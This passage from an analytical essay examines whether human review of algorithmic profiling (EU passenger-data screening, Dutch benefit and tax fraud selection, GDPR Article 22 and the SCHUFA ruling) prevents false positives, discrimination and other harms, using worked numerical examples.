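EDRi thinks that a system with an error rate of five in six is plainly unsuitable and that the Court should have said how precise the automated analysis has to be. It argues that if "some margin of error" can mean more than 80%, there is no real limit on what a state may use as long as someone reviews the matches afterwards. It also criticises the Court for ignoring confirmation bias and the pressure on police staff to intervene when a system raises an alarm. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) likewise finds that the judgment overlooks automation bias and problems with data quality.

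Thönnes and Vavoula argue that the low base rate makes very many false positives almost certain, since the system looks for a handful of terrorists and serious offenders among hundreds of millions of passengers. The parties discussed this at the hearing, but the Court did not address it in the judgment or say at what point false positives would make the system disproportionate. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that procedural safeguards can solve a statistical problem. They also object that the Court told member states to write clear rules for reviewers but gave little guidance on what the rules should contain. Officials who face thousands of false matches may be unable to examine each one properly, and selective adherence may lead them to believe the matches that fit their prejudices.

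The software can be useful even if its precision before review is low. In the example, it narrows a million travellers to about 5,000 and raises the chance that any one of them is an offender from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 57. That can be worthwhile if the next step takes few resources, does little harm and works well. Without review, the police would be justified in acting on every flag only if missing an offender were at least 56 times as bad as troubling an innocent traveller. After review, it would have to be only about three times as bad. Many people would accept that ratio for a few questions at the airport, but far fewer would accept it for an arrest.

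This defence assumes that the reviewer clears 95% of the innocent travellers, and nobody has shown that real reviewers do. The Court made the system's lawfulness depend on the review, but did not say how many of the matches passed on should be correct or how anyone would check. The criticism that the Court set no limit is therefore stronger than the claim that an error rate above 80% settles the matter.

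The critics also give the judgment credit. EDRi notes that a reviewer can work effectively only if the reasons for a match are intelligible, which rules out some of the tools police forces would like to buy. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, regards the ruling as a turning point because it sets constitutional standards for systems based on preset rules and amounts to a ban on machine learning in this area. The wording of the ban might not cover a model whose weights stay fixed after officials approve it, because such a model does not change its own criteria, but its reasoning could still be just as hard to follow.

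The Court also reduced the number of people to be screened. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that the Court rejected the use of the system on all flights within the EU unless a country faces a real terrorist threat. Without such a threat, states have to select particular routes, travel patterns or airports and justify their choice.

Screening only some routes can improve precision more than a better reviewer would. Suppose half of the 100 offenders travel on routes that carry only 100,000 of the million passengers. On those routes, the same software and reviewers would pass on about 40 offenders and 25 innocent people, so offenders would make up over 60% of the people passed on. The other 900,000 passengers would not be screened, including the other 50 offenders. The authorities would also need to know in advance which routes to choose.

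### What states have done since 2022

Governments first focused on keeping flights within the EU in the system. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights* quotes a note from the Czech presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, that cited "strong operational reasons" for continuing to cover them. Several countries saw significant disadvantages in screening only some flights, and the presidency suggested looking for alternatives that might comply with the ruling. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reports that in November 2022, members of the European Parliament worried that governments were trying to get around the ruling.

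In Germany, the Wiesbaden administrative court held that parliament had to reform the national PNR law and could not leave it to the Passenger Information Unit alone to implement the judgment. Thönnes and Vavoula agree, because they think elected legislators should decide the purpose of human review. They find similar gaps in the regulation on ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visa-exempt visitors. That regulation also provides for algorithmic screening, but it gives the national officials who handle the matches little guidance beyond an instruction to "assess" the risk.

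Almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) still urged national legislators to amend their laws as soon as possible. The board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, takes the ruling to mean that the facts a unit uses to target travellers must already be capable of creating a reasonable suspicion before the software runs. It treats the later review as an additional safeguard. A criterion that is right about one person in 57 would probably fail that test. If states adopted this reading, they would have to abandon their broadest criteria, which would prevent many false matches before human review. The board reissued the statement in July 2026, changing only a footnote for editorial reasons.

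In March 2024, EU legislators agreed on two regulations about the identity data that airlines collect at check-in. One of them sets criteria for selecting flights within the EU, which the European Data Protection Board considers consistent with the judgment. More reliable identity data should help reviewers with cases like Anna's, but not with Tomas's. The exchange of passenger data has also expanded beyond the EU, and new rules for Iceland and Switzerland take effect on 1 December 2026 (Nandkeolyar, 2026, *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland*).

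## Whether clearing wrongly flagged people ends discrimination and other harms

Even if reviewers cleared every air passenger whom the EU's screening software wrongly matched, the software might still have drawn more official attention to some groups than to others. People who claim benefits can easily notice such attention, because clearing them may mean going through their bank statements or visiting their homes.

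### Two groups that break the rules equally often

Suppose a benefit agency has 20,000 claimants, with 10,000 in group A and 10,000 in group B. In each group 2% have broken a rule, so each has 200 violators and 9,800 innocent people. The agency's system flags 10% of the innocent people in A but only 5% of those in B. Reviewers investigate everyone it flags and clear 90% of the flagged innocent people in each group.

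| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged and investigated | 980 | 490 | 490 | 2:1 |
| Wrongly sanctioned after the review | 98 | 49 | 49 | 2:1 |
| Wrongly sanctioned if the review clears only 80% in A | 196 | 49 | 147 | 4:1 |

The review shrinks the difference between the groups from 490 people to 49. But an innocent person in group A is still twice as likely as one in group B to be sanctioned (1% versus 0.5%), and twice as likely to have been investigated.

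To see why the ratio stays the same, let *f* be the share of innocent people whom the system flags and *c* the share of those whom the reviewers clear. The share who are wrongly sanctioned is *f*(1 − *c*), so the ratio between the groups is:

(*f*_A / *f*_B) × (1 − *c*_A) / (1 − *c*_B)

If reviewers clear the same share of wrongly flagged people in both groups, the second fraction is 1 and the ratio does not change. If they clear 80% in A and 90% in B, they miss 20% of the innocent people in A and 10% in B. The second fraction is then 0.20 / 0.10, or 2, so a fairly small difference in clearance rates doubles the ratio to 4:1. Reviewers do sometimes treat groups differently in this way, as the Kentucky bail judges did when they overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants.

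Reviewers could also correct the imbalance in wrongful sanctions. If they cleared 95% of the innocent people in A and 90% in B, they would wrongly sanction 49 people in each group. Perfect reviewers would wrongly sanction nobody. In both cases, they would still have investigated 980 innocent people in A and 490 in B, because those numbers depend only on whom the system selects.

### How selection distorts the records

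Now suppose that the system flags 60% of the violators in A and 30% of those in B, and that the reviewers confirm all of them. The agency records 120 violations in A and 60 in B. These records make people in A look twice as prone to break the rules as people in B, although the true rate is 2% in both groups. The reviewers judged all 180 people correctly, but the records are misleading because nobody investigated the other 80 violators in A and 140 in B.

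Comparing precision, the share of flagged people who are violators, is a common test of accuracy that would not reveal the problem. The system flagged 1,100 people in A, of whom 120 were violators, and 550 people in B, of whom 60 were. Precision is 11% in both groups, so a manager might conclude that the system flags A more often because more people in A break the rules. DWP's model for benefit advances similarly flagged non-UK nationals more often but about equally accurately. The two groups could really differ in how often they make fraudulent requests, but the example of A and B shows that the same pattern can arise without such a difference.

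Mistakes in the review distort the records further. If the agency records everyone it sanctions, the totals are 218 in A and 109 in B. If the reviewers clear only 80% of the innocent people in A, its total rises to 316, and A looks almost three times as prone to violations as B.

The records can then influence the next round of selection, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose the agency responds to the 120 and 60 violations by moving 220 checks from B to A, and next year makes 1,320 checks in A and 330 in B. If the checks are as precise as before, it will record 144 violations in A and 36 in B. The apparent ratio will rise from 2:1 to 4:1, though nobody has changed their behaviour.

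Feedback can preserve the gap without widening it. If the agency divides next year's 1,650 checks in proportion to the recorded violations, A will again get 1,100 and B 550, and each year's records will seem to confirm the imbalance.

Amnesty International describes an authority that selects people with high healthcare costs for fraud checks. Chronically ill people will then be checked more often, so the authority will find more violations among them, and its data will seem to show that high healthcare costs are a sign of fraud. Amnesty cites Dutch reporting that the tax administration did check chronically ill people more often because of their healthcare costs. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a temporary commission that has advised the Dutch government on discrimination since 2022, adds that several feedback loops like this can operate at once and distort the data quickly.

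An agency can detect the distortion by checking people at random. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 people from each group would contain about 20 violators per group. Chance could put either number anywhere between about 11 and 29, so the agency would need larger samples to rule out a moderate difference. Caf's model did not have this particular distortion because its training files were a random sample.

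### Unequal treatment before the review

Amnesty International objects that human review comes too late. It argues that models learn from data reflecting earlier discrimination and poverty, so they select people from marginalised groups more often. An agency that subjects these people to extra scrutiny treats them as suspects, whatever the official handling the case intends. If the agency has no objective justification for this difference in treatment, it has discriminated before a reviewer opens the file. Amnesty therefore wants its proposed ban to apply even where a human makes the final decision.

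Amnesty also says it has documented officials who could not override what they called a clear error. Giving officials more authority could solve that problem, and better training might reduce automation bias. Neither would answer the objection about timing, which holds even for the perfect reviewers in the example.

The timing objection shows that a review comes too late to prevent unequal selection, but unequal selection is discriminatory only if it is unjustified. Amnesty argues that it is unjustified because profiling in these fields is harmful and ineffective. It bases this on a survey of 133 peer-reviewed publications and its own earlier investigations, and did not examine new individual cases.

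In Caf's random sample, households with a child over 19 were more likely than others to have been overpaid, and that would be true even if nobody knew why. Amnesty therefore overstates part of the case against effectiveness when it says that a correlation shows nothing meaningful about how likely someone is to break a rule unless researchers have ruled out a spurious connection and identified a cause. Its argument is stronger on the separate question of whether the agency may act on the correlation.

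The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. It called on the Dutch government to stop all current and planned data-driven profiling and instead check people at random or check everyone. Its report does not discuss human review of flagged cases as a safeguard.

Such review would not be enough, however, because, as the commission points out, a system's discriminatory effect is not always visible in individual decisions, appeals or complaints. An official with Ruth's file can find out that her son has no job, but the file does not show how often the system flags innocent people from her ethnic group compared with others. Another thousand files would not show this either if they contained only flagged people. The commission concludes that the government has to look for discrimination before it uses a system and can't simply correct it afterwards.

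If the government keeps profiling anyway, the commission wants it to prove beforehand that each system is necessary and proportionate and has no discriminatory effects. Privacy First's *Commissiedebat 21 mei 2026 inzake Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2026) is a letter to parliament from two rights groups. They want the call to stop profiling to cover companies too, especially banks, which the law requires to check their customers for money laundering.

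### What selection did to Dutch students and parents

Two Dutch cases explain much of the commission's concern. In the first, the student finance agency DUO checked whether students who received a grant for living away from home really did so. Its selection method led it to check a disproportionate number of students with a migration background. In 2024 DUO apologised for indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as ethnicity or sex.

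The selection was also less useful than DUO had assumed. According to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, researchers found that several of the risk factors DUO had used for years did not work. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme says DUO had not looked hard enough for alternatives to its algorithm.

A student who was entitled to the grant could be harmed well before any decision. To establish where someone lives, investigators can ask where they sleep, whom they live with and why they are so often at their parents' house. They can also visit the home, and the College voor de Rechten van de Mens counts home visits among the very burdensome checks, along with body searches and public arrests. It warns that people may experience a check as an accusation even though they are not legally suspects. If a reviewer ends the investigation with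 an apology, the student keeps the grant but has already had to answer the questions.

The second case, the childcare benefits scandal, did far more damage. The tax administration's benefits office used the nationality, including dual nationality, of parents receiving childcare benefit. According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, this affected how often and how intensively it checked them for fraud and reclaimed money. The office also considered people with the highest benefits the most likely to commit fraud. Since parents with the lowest incomes were entitled to the highest benefits, this rule selected people largely for being poor.

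The College voor de Rechten van de Mens later analysed the office's methods and found that parents of non-Dutch origin were considerably more likely to be selected for several forms of supervision. There was no objective justification for the difference. Since 2023 the College has ruled on dozens of individual cases and found both direct and indirect discrimination.

Many of the harms would have been difficult for a reviewer to repair:

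- **Suspicion.** In 2013 a new law treated any culpable failure to provide information as fraud, although the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, had recommended reserving the word for deliberate deceit. People who had made an honest mistake on a form could become fraudsters in the eyes of the state. An official might establish quite correctly that a form was incomplete, and the parent would still carry the label.
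- **Delay.** In May 2013 the responsible state secretary announced that applicants with a raised risk of fraud would no longer receive benefits in advance. Under such a policy a family has to pay for childcare itself while it waits for an official to clear it, so the flag alone can cause hardship.
- **Debt.** The benefits office reclaimed benefits and imposed high fines. Young people affected by the scandal were still describing debts and a loss of trust in 2026.
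- **Burden of proof.** Parents had little or no access to their own files, which made it hard to show that they had done nothing wrong.

Discrimination was even harder to prove. In the Netherlands, a person who complains of discrimination must present facts that make it plausible before the authority has to justify itself. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens points out that people usually see only their own case, while the authority holds the figures that would reveal a pattern. A parent cleared by a reviewer would have had even less reason to look for such a pattern.

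The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme does not report what the officials who examined flagged students and parents did, or how many people they cleared, so its account can't show whether they reduced or added to the effects of the selection. It does describe how staff at the tax administration, the benefits office and customs used a related risk model. An investigation by the accounting firm KPMG found that the model contained second nationalities and that users regularly searched it by postcode and surname. Postcodes and surnames can reveal ethnic background, so officials who search by them can single out a minority much as an algorithm can.

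A flag can also remain on record after the review. The commission notes that being blacklisted or classified as a risk may restrict people for a long time. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration for unlawfully processing personal data in its register of fraud signals. If other departments can see that an official investigated Ruth but not that the official found nothing, clearing her ends that investigation but doesn't prevent others.

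### What a light check costs

The review still has value. In the example, it saves 882 innocent people in group A and 441 in group B from a wrongful sanction. If the sanction is a debt that could make a family lose its home, this matters far more than the unpleasantness of the check. Group A benefits most, since two thirds of the people spared belong to it. An agency that kept its system but abolished the review would make things worse for the group it already selects too often.

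A defender of profiling might argue that a quick check hardly harms anyone. DWP makes this kind of argument when it points to the short delay for flagged requests. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens accepts that the kind of check matters. It contrasts a home visit with an extra look at the population register that the person never notices, although the register check still intrudes on privacy.

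The order of the steps can therefore greatly affect how many innocent people are questioned. Suppose the agency in the example first checks every flagged claim against wage records, clears 90% of the innocent people, and contacts only the rest. Then 98 innocent people in A and 49 in B have to answer questions, instead of 980 and 490. The ratio is still 2:1, but 1,323 fewer innocent people are questioned.

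This defence is weaker when many agencies profile the same population. Suppose five agencies each check 10% of the innocent people in A and 5% of those in B every year, and choose them independently. Each year, 41% of innocent people in A and 23% in B will be checked at least once, and 8.1% and 2.3% will be checked at least twice. The ratio between the groups is therefore about 3.6:1 for repeated checks, compared with 2:1 for checks by a single agency. If the agencies rely on similar traits, repeated checks will be even more common.

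The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme uses the term "cumulative discrimination" for discrimination that builds up across several agencies' checks. Under the existing Dutch guidelines, each agency assesses its own system, so five agencies may each find their checks proportionate without anyone considering their combined effect. The commission recommends a central supervisor to look at that effect.

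It also cites research linking repeated experiences of discrimination to economic vulnerability, less participation in society and lower trust in institutions. The link does not establish that discrimination causes all three, because people in financial difficulty also deal with more agencies and so have more chances to experience it. But it suggests that the harm of a check depends partly on how many came before. A letter asking for a payslip is a nuisance to someone officials have never questioned, but it may do more harm to someone who has received one from a different office every few months.

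### When unequal selection can be justified

Some unequal selection is lawful. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens mentions that the Dutch tax administration checks mortgage deductions more often in the year someone buys a home, because first claims contain more errors. Few people would call these extra checks discrimination. The law is much stricter when selection disadvantages an ethnic group.

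An agency may never use ethnicity itself in a risk profile, even if statistics show that one group breaks a rule more often. The reasons in the College's framework are that it is unjust to hold some members' conduct against the whole group and that the statistics may reflect earlier selective checks. Differences between ethnic groups in crime figures also often largely disappear once researchers account for income and similar factors. Nationality is acceptable only in rare cases where citizenship itself is relevant to the rule, such as when a bank enforces international sanctions against a particular country.

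A neutral criterion, such as a postcode, that affects one ethnic group more than others has to pass a four-step test. The agency must have a legitimate aim. Its profile must find more violations than random checks would. There must be no reasonable alternative that treats the groups more equally, and the benefits must outweigh the harm. The agency has to prove all of this.

Suppose A and B are ethnic groups and the system in the example uses only neutral criteria. Catching people who break benefit rules is a legitimate aim. The system also finds more violations than random checks, because 11% of the people it flags are violators, compared with 2% of all claimants. Now suppose the agency could drop a few criteria and use a second model that flags 7.5% of innocent people and 43% of violators in both groups. That model would flag 735 innocent people in each group, the same total as before, and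 find 172 violators instead of 180.

The first model would then fail the third step. Under the framework, an alternative is reasonable even if it is slightly more expensive or less effective, so eight extra violations would not justify checking twice as many innocent people in A as in B.

The quality of the human review matters mainly in the fourth step, where the agency has to weigh how burdensome the checks are, how unequally they fall and how much stigma they create. A careful review that clears people quickly reduces the burden, which makes the selection easier to justify and so can affect whether it is discriminatory. But review can't justify a profile that works no better than chance or has a fairer alternative. DUO's criteria were ineffective, for example, so treating people more kindly during inspections could not have justified them.

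The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme reports that a working group drafting Dutch standards for profiling algorithms split over whether a government profile that disadvantages an ethnic group could ever pass the whole test. The majority thinks a justification is possible in theory. Amnesty International and two other organisations in the group say that none exists in practice and that the standards should not leave room for one.

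The majority's position seems right in principle, because the law allows for a justification and the stakes vary enormously. A profile that helped to prevent an attack would be much easier to justify than one that recovered small overpayments. For benefit checks, however, the two positions may differ little in practice. An agency would have to show that it had looked for fairer alternatives and found none that worked nearly as well, and the commission finds that agencies often do not even publish evidence that their systems are effective.

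### Random checks and checks of everyone

If an agency selects people at random, every claimant has the same chance of being checked. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme and Amnesty International both favour random selection and describe it as an effective way to enforce rules without singling out particular groups. The main objection is that random checks bother more innocent people for each violation they find.

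| | Profiling | Random, same number of checks | Random, same number of violations found | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 1,650 | 1,650 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| Violations found | 180 | 33 | 180 | 400 |
| Innocent people checked in A | 980 | about 809 | 4,410 | 9,800 |
| Innocent people checked in B | 490 | about 809 | 4,410 | 9,800 |
| Innocent people checked per violation found | 8 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

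With the same number of checks, random selection treats the groups equally and reduces the burden on A, but it finds 147 fewer violations. The agency would have to check 4,410 innocent people in each group to find as many violations as the profile did. People in A would then be no worse off than people in B, but they would face four and a half times as many checks as before. Whether that is better for them depends on how much of the harm comes from the check itself and how much from being singled out.

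Real systems often have a smaller advantage than the one in this example. The earlier French model found a debt a little over twice as often as random checks did. It therefore selected roughly two households without a debt for each debt it found, compared with nearly six for random checks. The comparison is rough, but a threefold difference is too large to ignore. The commission is right that many agencies have never shown that profiling beats random checks, but the objection still holds for those that have.

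Amnesty replies that states must avoid discrimination even if they need more inspectors or lose some money to wrong payments, and points out that the EU's highest court does not accept purely budgetary reasons for unequal treatment. This is a good answer to an agency that complains about costs, but it does not address the thousands of additional innocent people whom inspectors would visit at home. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens notes that some agencies use profiling partly to spare people unnecessary checks.

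An agency could also decide to find fewer violations. This may be less harmful than it sounds, because enforcement is meant to get people to follow the rules, and the number of violations found is a poor measure of that. The commission raises the theoretical possibility that profiling could even reduce compliance if people outside the profile realise they are unlikely to be checked. In the example, a violator in B has a 30% chance of being flagged, against 60% in A. But the higher risk in A could deter people there, so the overall effect might go either way.

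Amnesty International also recommends preventing violations with simpler procedures, plain-language guidance and help desks. These measures would be particularly useful where most overpayments are honest mistakes. Parents in Ruth's city sometimes forget to report what their children earn, and a reminder when a child turns 19 would reach all of them without treating anyone as a suspect.

Checking everyone makes most sense when the check is light and the data are reliable. Home visits to all 20,000 claimants would be absurd, but if the city could compare every claim with monthly wage records, it would find the neighbour's unreported income without needing to contact Ruth. An investigator would then act on a discrepancy in one household's records instead of its resemblance to other households. The city would have to process all its claimants' wage data, though, and Robodebt showed the harm an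 agency can do when it compares everyone's records using the wrong figures.

Equal selection also does not guarantee equal results. Suppose the agency checks 1,650 people at random, including about 809 innocent people in each group, and its reviewers again clear 80% of those in A and 90% of those in B. The agency will wrongly sanction about 162 people in A and 81 in B, the same 2:1 ratio as when the system selected unequally and the reviewers were fair.

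## What the law counts as meaningful human intervention

In the EU, human review can determine whether a decision is lawful, even if the reviewer leaves the result unchanged. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone, but the restriction does not apply if a person genuinely takes part. Agencies and companies therefore have a strong incentive to describe their staff's involvement as genuine, and regulators and courts have had to decide when it is.

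### The rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automated refusal of child benefit has a legal effect because it changes the person's legal position. Automatically rejecting an online loan application changes no existing right but can still affect the applicant significantly.

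Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right but works as a prohibition. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), an opinion from the Dutch data protection authority, explains that an organisation can break the rule just by setting up its process in the wrong way, even if nobody has objected.

The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may let a computer decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law allows it and contains suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks public bodies relying on a national law should normally offer the same. Stricter limits apply to sensitive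 data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

A human can therefore play two legal roles. A decision falls outside Article 22 if an official genuinely takes part before it is made. If the law allows a computer to decide alone, someone who disagrees with the result can seek human intervention as a remedy.

The right to be heard can also prevent full automation. Dutch agencies must often let people respond before deciding against them, and a computer can't predict what they will say. Agencies may skip this step for financial decisions, but only if a later objection can completely undo the harm. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore expects a system to set aside surprising or relatively large bills that could force someone into irreversible steps, so that the person can respond first.

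### Authority, competence and all the relevant data

Article 22 does not define human intervention, so the EU's data protection authorities defined it in joint guidelines finalised in 2018. *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024), by Pels Rijcken, the law firm that advises the Dutch state, sets out their test. The intervention must be more than symbolic. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding, but they carry a lot of weight in practice.

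Suppose Ruth's city billed her because of her score, after an official approved the bill. The official would lack authority if they were not allowed to cancel the bill, and competence if they did not understand the rule on children's earnings. Even with both, the official would fail to consider all the relevant data if they looked only at the score and ignored a letter in the file about Ruth's son losing his job.

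The test is less clear if the decisive document is not in the file. "All the relevant data" could mean everything the agency already has, or everything it would need to decide correctly. An example in the guidelines gives some support to the broader reading. In it, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the system's recommendation and takes other factors into account. But those factors need not be new facts about the person the decision is about, and the guidelines do not expressly require the reviewer to look for any.

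Dutch administrative law fills part of this gap by requiring an agency to gather the relevant facts it needs before it decides. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concludes that a person should assess the case if the agency may hold relevant information that its system can't take into account. The letter about Ruth's son would be such information. This duty helps claimants in other countries only if their own law contains something similar.

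### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which one company calculated a credit score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and sells the results to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but SCHUFA disclosed only its general method and kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

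In case C-634/21, the Court examined whether the calculation itself met the three conditions of Article 22:

1. **There must be a decision.** The Court gave this word a broad meaning, which can include calculating a probability about someone.
2. **The decision must be solely automated.** SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, and a computer carried it out.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** According to the German court that had referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal, so the score affected the applicant at least significantly.

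The Court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise people would face a gap in protection. The lender usually can't explain a score it did not calculate, and the credit agency would not have to explain it because it would not count as having made the decision. The Court did not rule that SCHUFA had broken the law, since the German court still had to establish whether an exception applied.

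#### A reviewer who has only the score

Suppose a lender requires an employee to approve each refusal. The employee may override the score but knows nothing else about the applicants. If the score is as good as its data allow, overriding it cannot make the decisions more accurate, so it makes sense for the employee to follow it. The lender then draws strongly on the score, and the employee's power to override it makes no difference.

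The employee could instead toss a coin and approve half of the applicants with low scores. The lender would no longer draw so strongly on the score, and its process might fall outside the ruling. But the approved applicants would be no more likely to repay than the rejected ones. A useless review can therefore pass a test based only on how much the score influences the outcome.

The same test can also count against a good review. Two lenders might each receive 1,000 applications with low scores and refuse 950. At one, an employee signs the refusals unread and approves 50 applications at random. At the other, an employee checks every applicant's payslips and debts, and approves the 50 who have since moved to better-paid jobs. Both lenders follow the score 95% of the time, but only the second employee has corrected individual errors. A high rate of agreement is a reason to suspect that a reviewer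 relies on the score, but, as with the Wisconsin bail judge, it is not proof.

The scope of the ruling is disputed, and Pels Rijcken describes two readings. The ruling may apply only when one organisation calculates the score and another makes the final decision. Or "solely" automated decisions may always include those that rest mainly on automated processing, even within a single organisation. The difference matters more for a reviewer who looks at the file but relies mainly on the score than for one who approves whatever the system recommends, because the regulators' guidelines already treat such automatic approval as no intervention.

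### Whether a flag is already a decision

A low credit score leads to a refusal, whereas Ruth's score leads only to a check. The Dutch tax authority and benefits office used automated criteria to choose which tax returns and benefit applications their staff would examine. The Dutch Ministry of Finance asked Pels Rijcken whether Article 22 also covers this kind of selection. Dutch law allows public bodies to make many automated decisions, but not ones based on profiling. If Article 22 covered the selection, parliament would have to authorise it in a specific law.

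Most of the criteria clearly involved profiling, including the one that led to extra checks on first-time mortgage deductions. Comparing a deduction with the legal maximum is not profiling, because it applies a rule without predicting anything about the person. But Pels Rijcken warned that ten profiling criteria among a thousand would make the whole selection profiling.

In March 2024 the firm concluded that the selection very probably affected people significantly. Someone selected may have to supply more information and wait longer for a decision. Officials are more likely to find mistakes in their return, and may select them again in later years. The firm acknowledged the counterarguments that a check does not itself change how much tax a person owes, and that the authority may check anyone.

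Pels Rijcken relied partly on a case against the taxi platform Ola, which gave its drivers a fraud score. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the score affected the drivers significantly because it determined whether Ola would take further measures and could imply a serious accusation. The court held this even though Ola had eventually classified the drivers in the case as not suspected. One of them had struggled to get the suspicion removed. Pels Rijcken thought this case and one about a Dutch government fraud-detection system suggested that courts would judge a selection separately from any decision that followed. If so, a careful human assessment afterwards would not take the selection outside Article 22.

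The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reached a different practical conclusion in October 2024. It agreed that selecting someone is a decision based on profiling, but it did not agree that an ordinary check affects people significantly. Answering extra questions takes some time, and anyone who files a tax return can expect that officials may correct it. People are not significantly affected merely because officials are more likely to find their mistakes, since they end up owing what the law requires of everyone in their position.

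The authority considers that other consequences can also be significant, such as intrusive investigations that recur because of one old selection, a risk label that the agency automatically shares with others, or an unannounced home visit that results from the selection alone.

The authority therefore accepts automated selection without a specific law if five conditions are met. The agency must investigate and address the risk of discrimination before using the system, and check for discrimination periodically afterwards. The selection may have consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention, and must not automatically have other significant effects. The person must also be able to find out about the selection.

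#### What the official has to check

According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the official must know how the selection works and how it influences the final decision. The official must also check whether the assumption behind the selection is true in each case. For Ruth, the assumption is that her son may have a job whose pay she has not reported, so the official has to find out whether he has one. Her score can't show that. This check comes close to requiring what earlier sections called additional information.

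The timing of human intervention also matters. If the city sends an investigator to Ruth's home simply because she scored above 0.20, the decision to visit is in effect automated, and even an open-minded investigator arrives too late to change it. An official could intervene in time by looking up her son's wages first and then deciding whether a visit is necessary.

It is harder to justify requiring officials to know how the selection works in every case. DWP hides its model's involvement from the staff who review benefit advances, so on a strict reading their review would fail the Dutch authority's test even if they examined every relevant document. But a wage record would clear Ruth whether or not the official knew why the system had selected her. Knowing how the system works matters more when the official has to judge how far to trust a score, or whether to investigate at all.

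*Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) summarises the objections legal scholars raised to the opinion. Fatma Çapkurt argued that the authority concentrates on what the official knows, whereas the test in the SCHUFA ruling is how much the profiling influences what the official does. Three other scholars found that the case law better supports treating the selection itself as an automated decision if it significantly affects people. The authority replied that it had been advising on a specific tax procedure and had not meant to analyse Article 22 in isolation.

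The authority is probably right that a routine question about a tax return should not require its own act of parliament. Its reasoning is weaker for people whom several agencies select repeatedly, because each check may look minor by itself. If Pels Rijcken is right, however, better reviewers would not solve the legal problem, because the selection happens before they open the file. Solving it would require legislation, a different way of selecting people or milder consequences.

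The Dutch government adopted the authority's position. In its answers to parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025), it admitted that nobody has definitively settled what makes human intervention meaningful. It also said that, as far as it knew, agencies used automated selection only to decide whether action was needed, and that consequences followed only after meaningful intervention.

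### What Dutch agencies could show

Less than six weeks later, the data protection authority questioned whether this was true of the tax authority. Its letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), was based on the tax authority's own answers. The tax authority was using more than 100 selection tools. For more than half of these tools, the selection criteria were based on general experience or the reasons for the criteria were undocumented. In some cases there was no human intervention, or the tax authority did not know whether there was any.

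This does not prove that the tools were unlawful, because the law does not require human intervention for a selection without significant effects. But the missing documentation undermines the review as well as the selection, because an official can't check whether an assumption is true of a taxpayer if nobody recorded it.

The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, submitted a plan by the deadline of 1 December 2025. It committed to testing its tools against the opinion and assessing whether any of them needed a specific law after all. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) called the plan a solid basis but said success would depend on how the tax authority carried it out. The tax authority aims to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and then repair any faults. If it falls behind, the regulator may use stronger enforcement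 measures.

Other agencies were also more confident than their evidence justified. Drouen and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 86 public bodies but received only 36 complete responses, so they relied largely on group interviews with 11 of the bodies. Nearly all of the 11 said that an official examined the substance of each selected file. Many also insisted that the selection did not influence the official's judgement, but they offered no evidence for this. The researchers wondered whether officials might read a file more strictly when they know a system has selected it. They did not observe any reviews themselves, and they recommended further research.

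Human intervention varied widely among the organisations interviewed. One said that an official who merely initials a result is still carrying out the computer's decision. Another used to make its staff follow fixed steps after a selection, but had since given them discretion so that their involvement would be meaningful. Some organisations told staff how the system had reached its result, while others deliberately withheld this to avoid bias. One admitted that it did not quite meet the regulator's standard, because its staff received no explanation of what the system had done.

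The organisations generally did not mention the selection in their decisions, although the regulator expects them to tell people the reason for it no later than when they issue the decision. Someone in Ruth's position would then not know there was an assumption to dispute.

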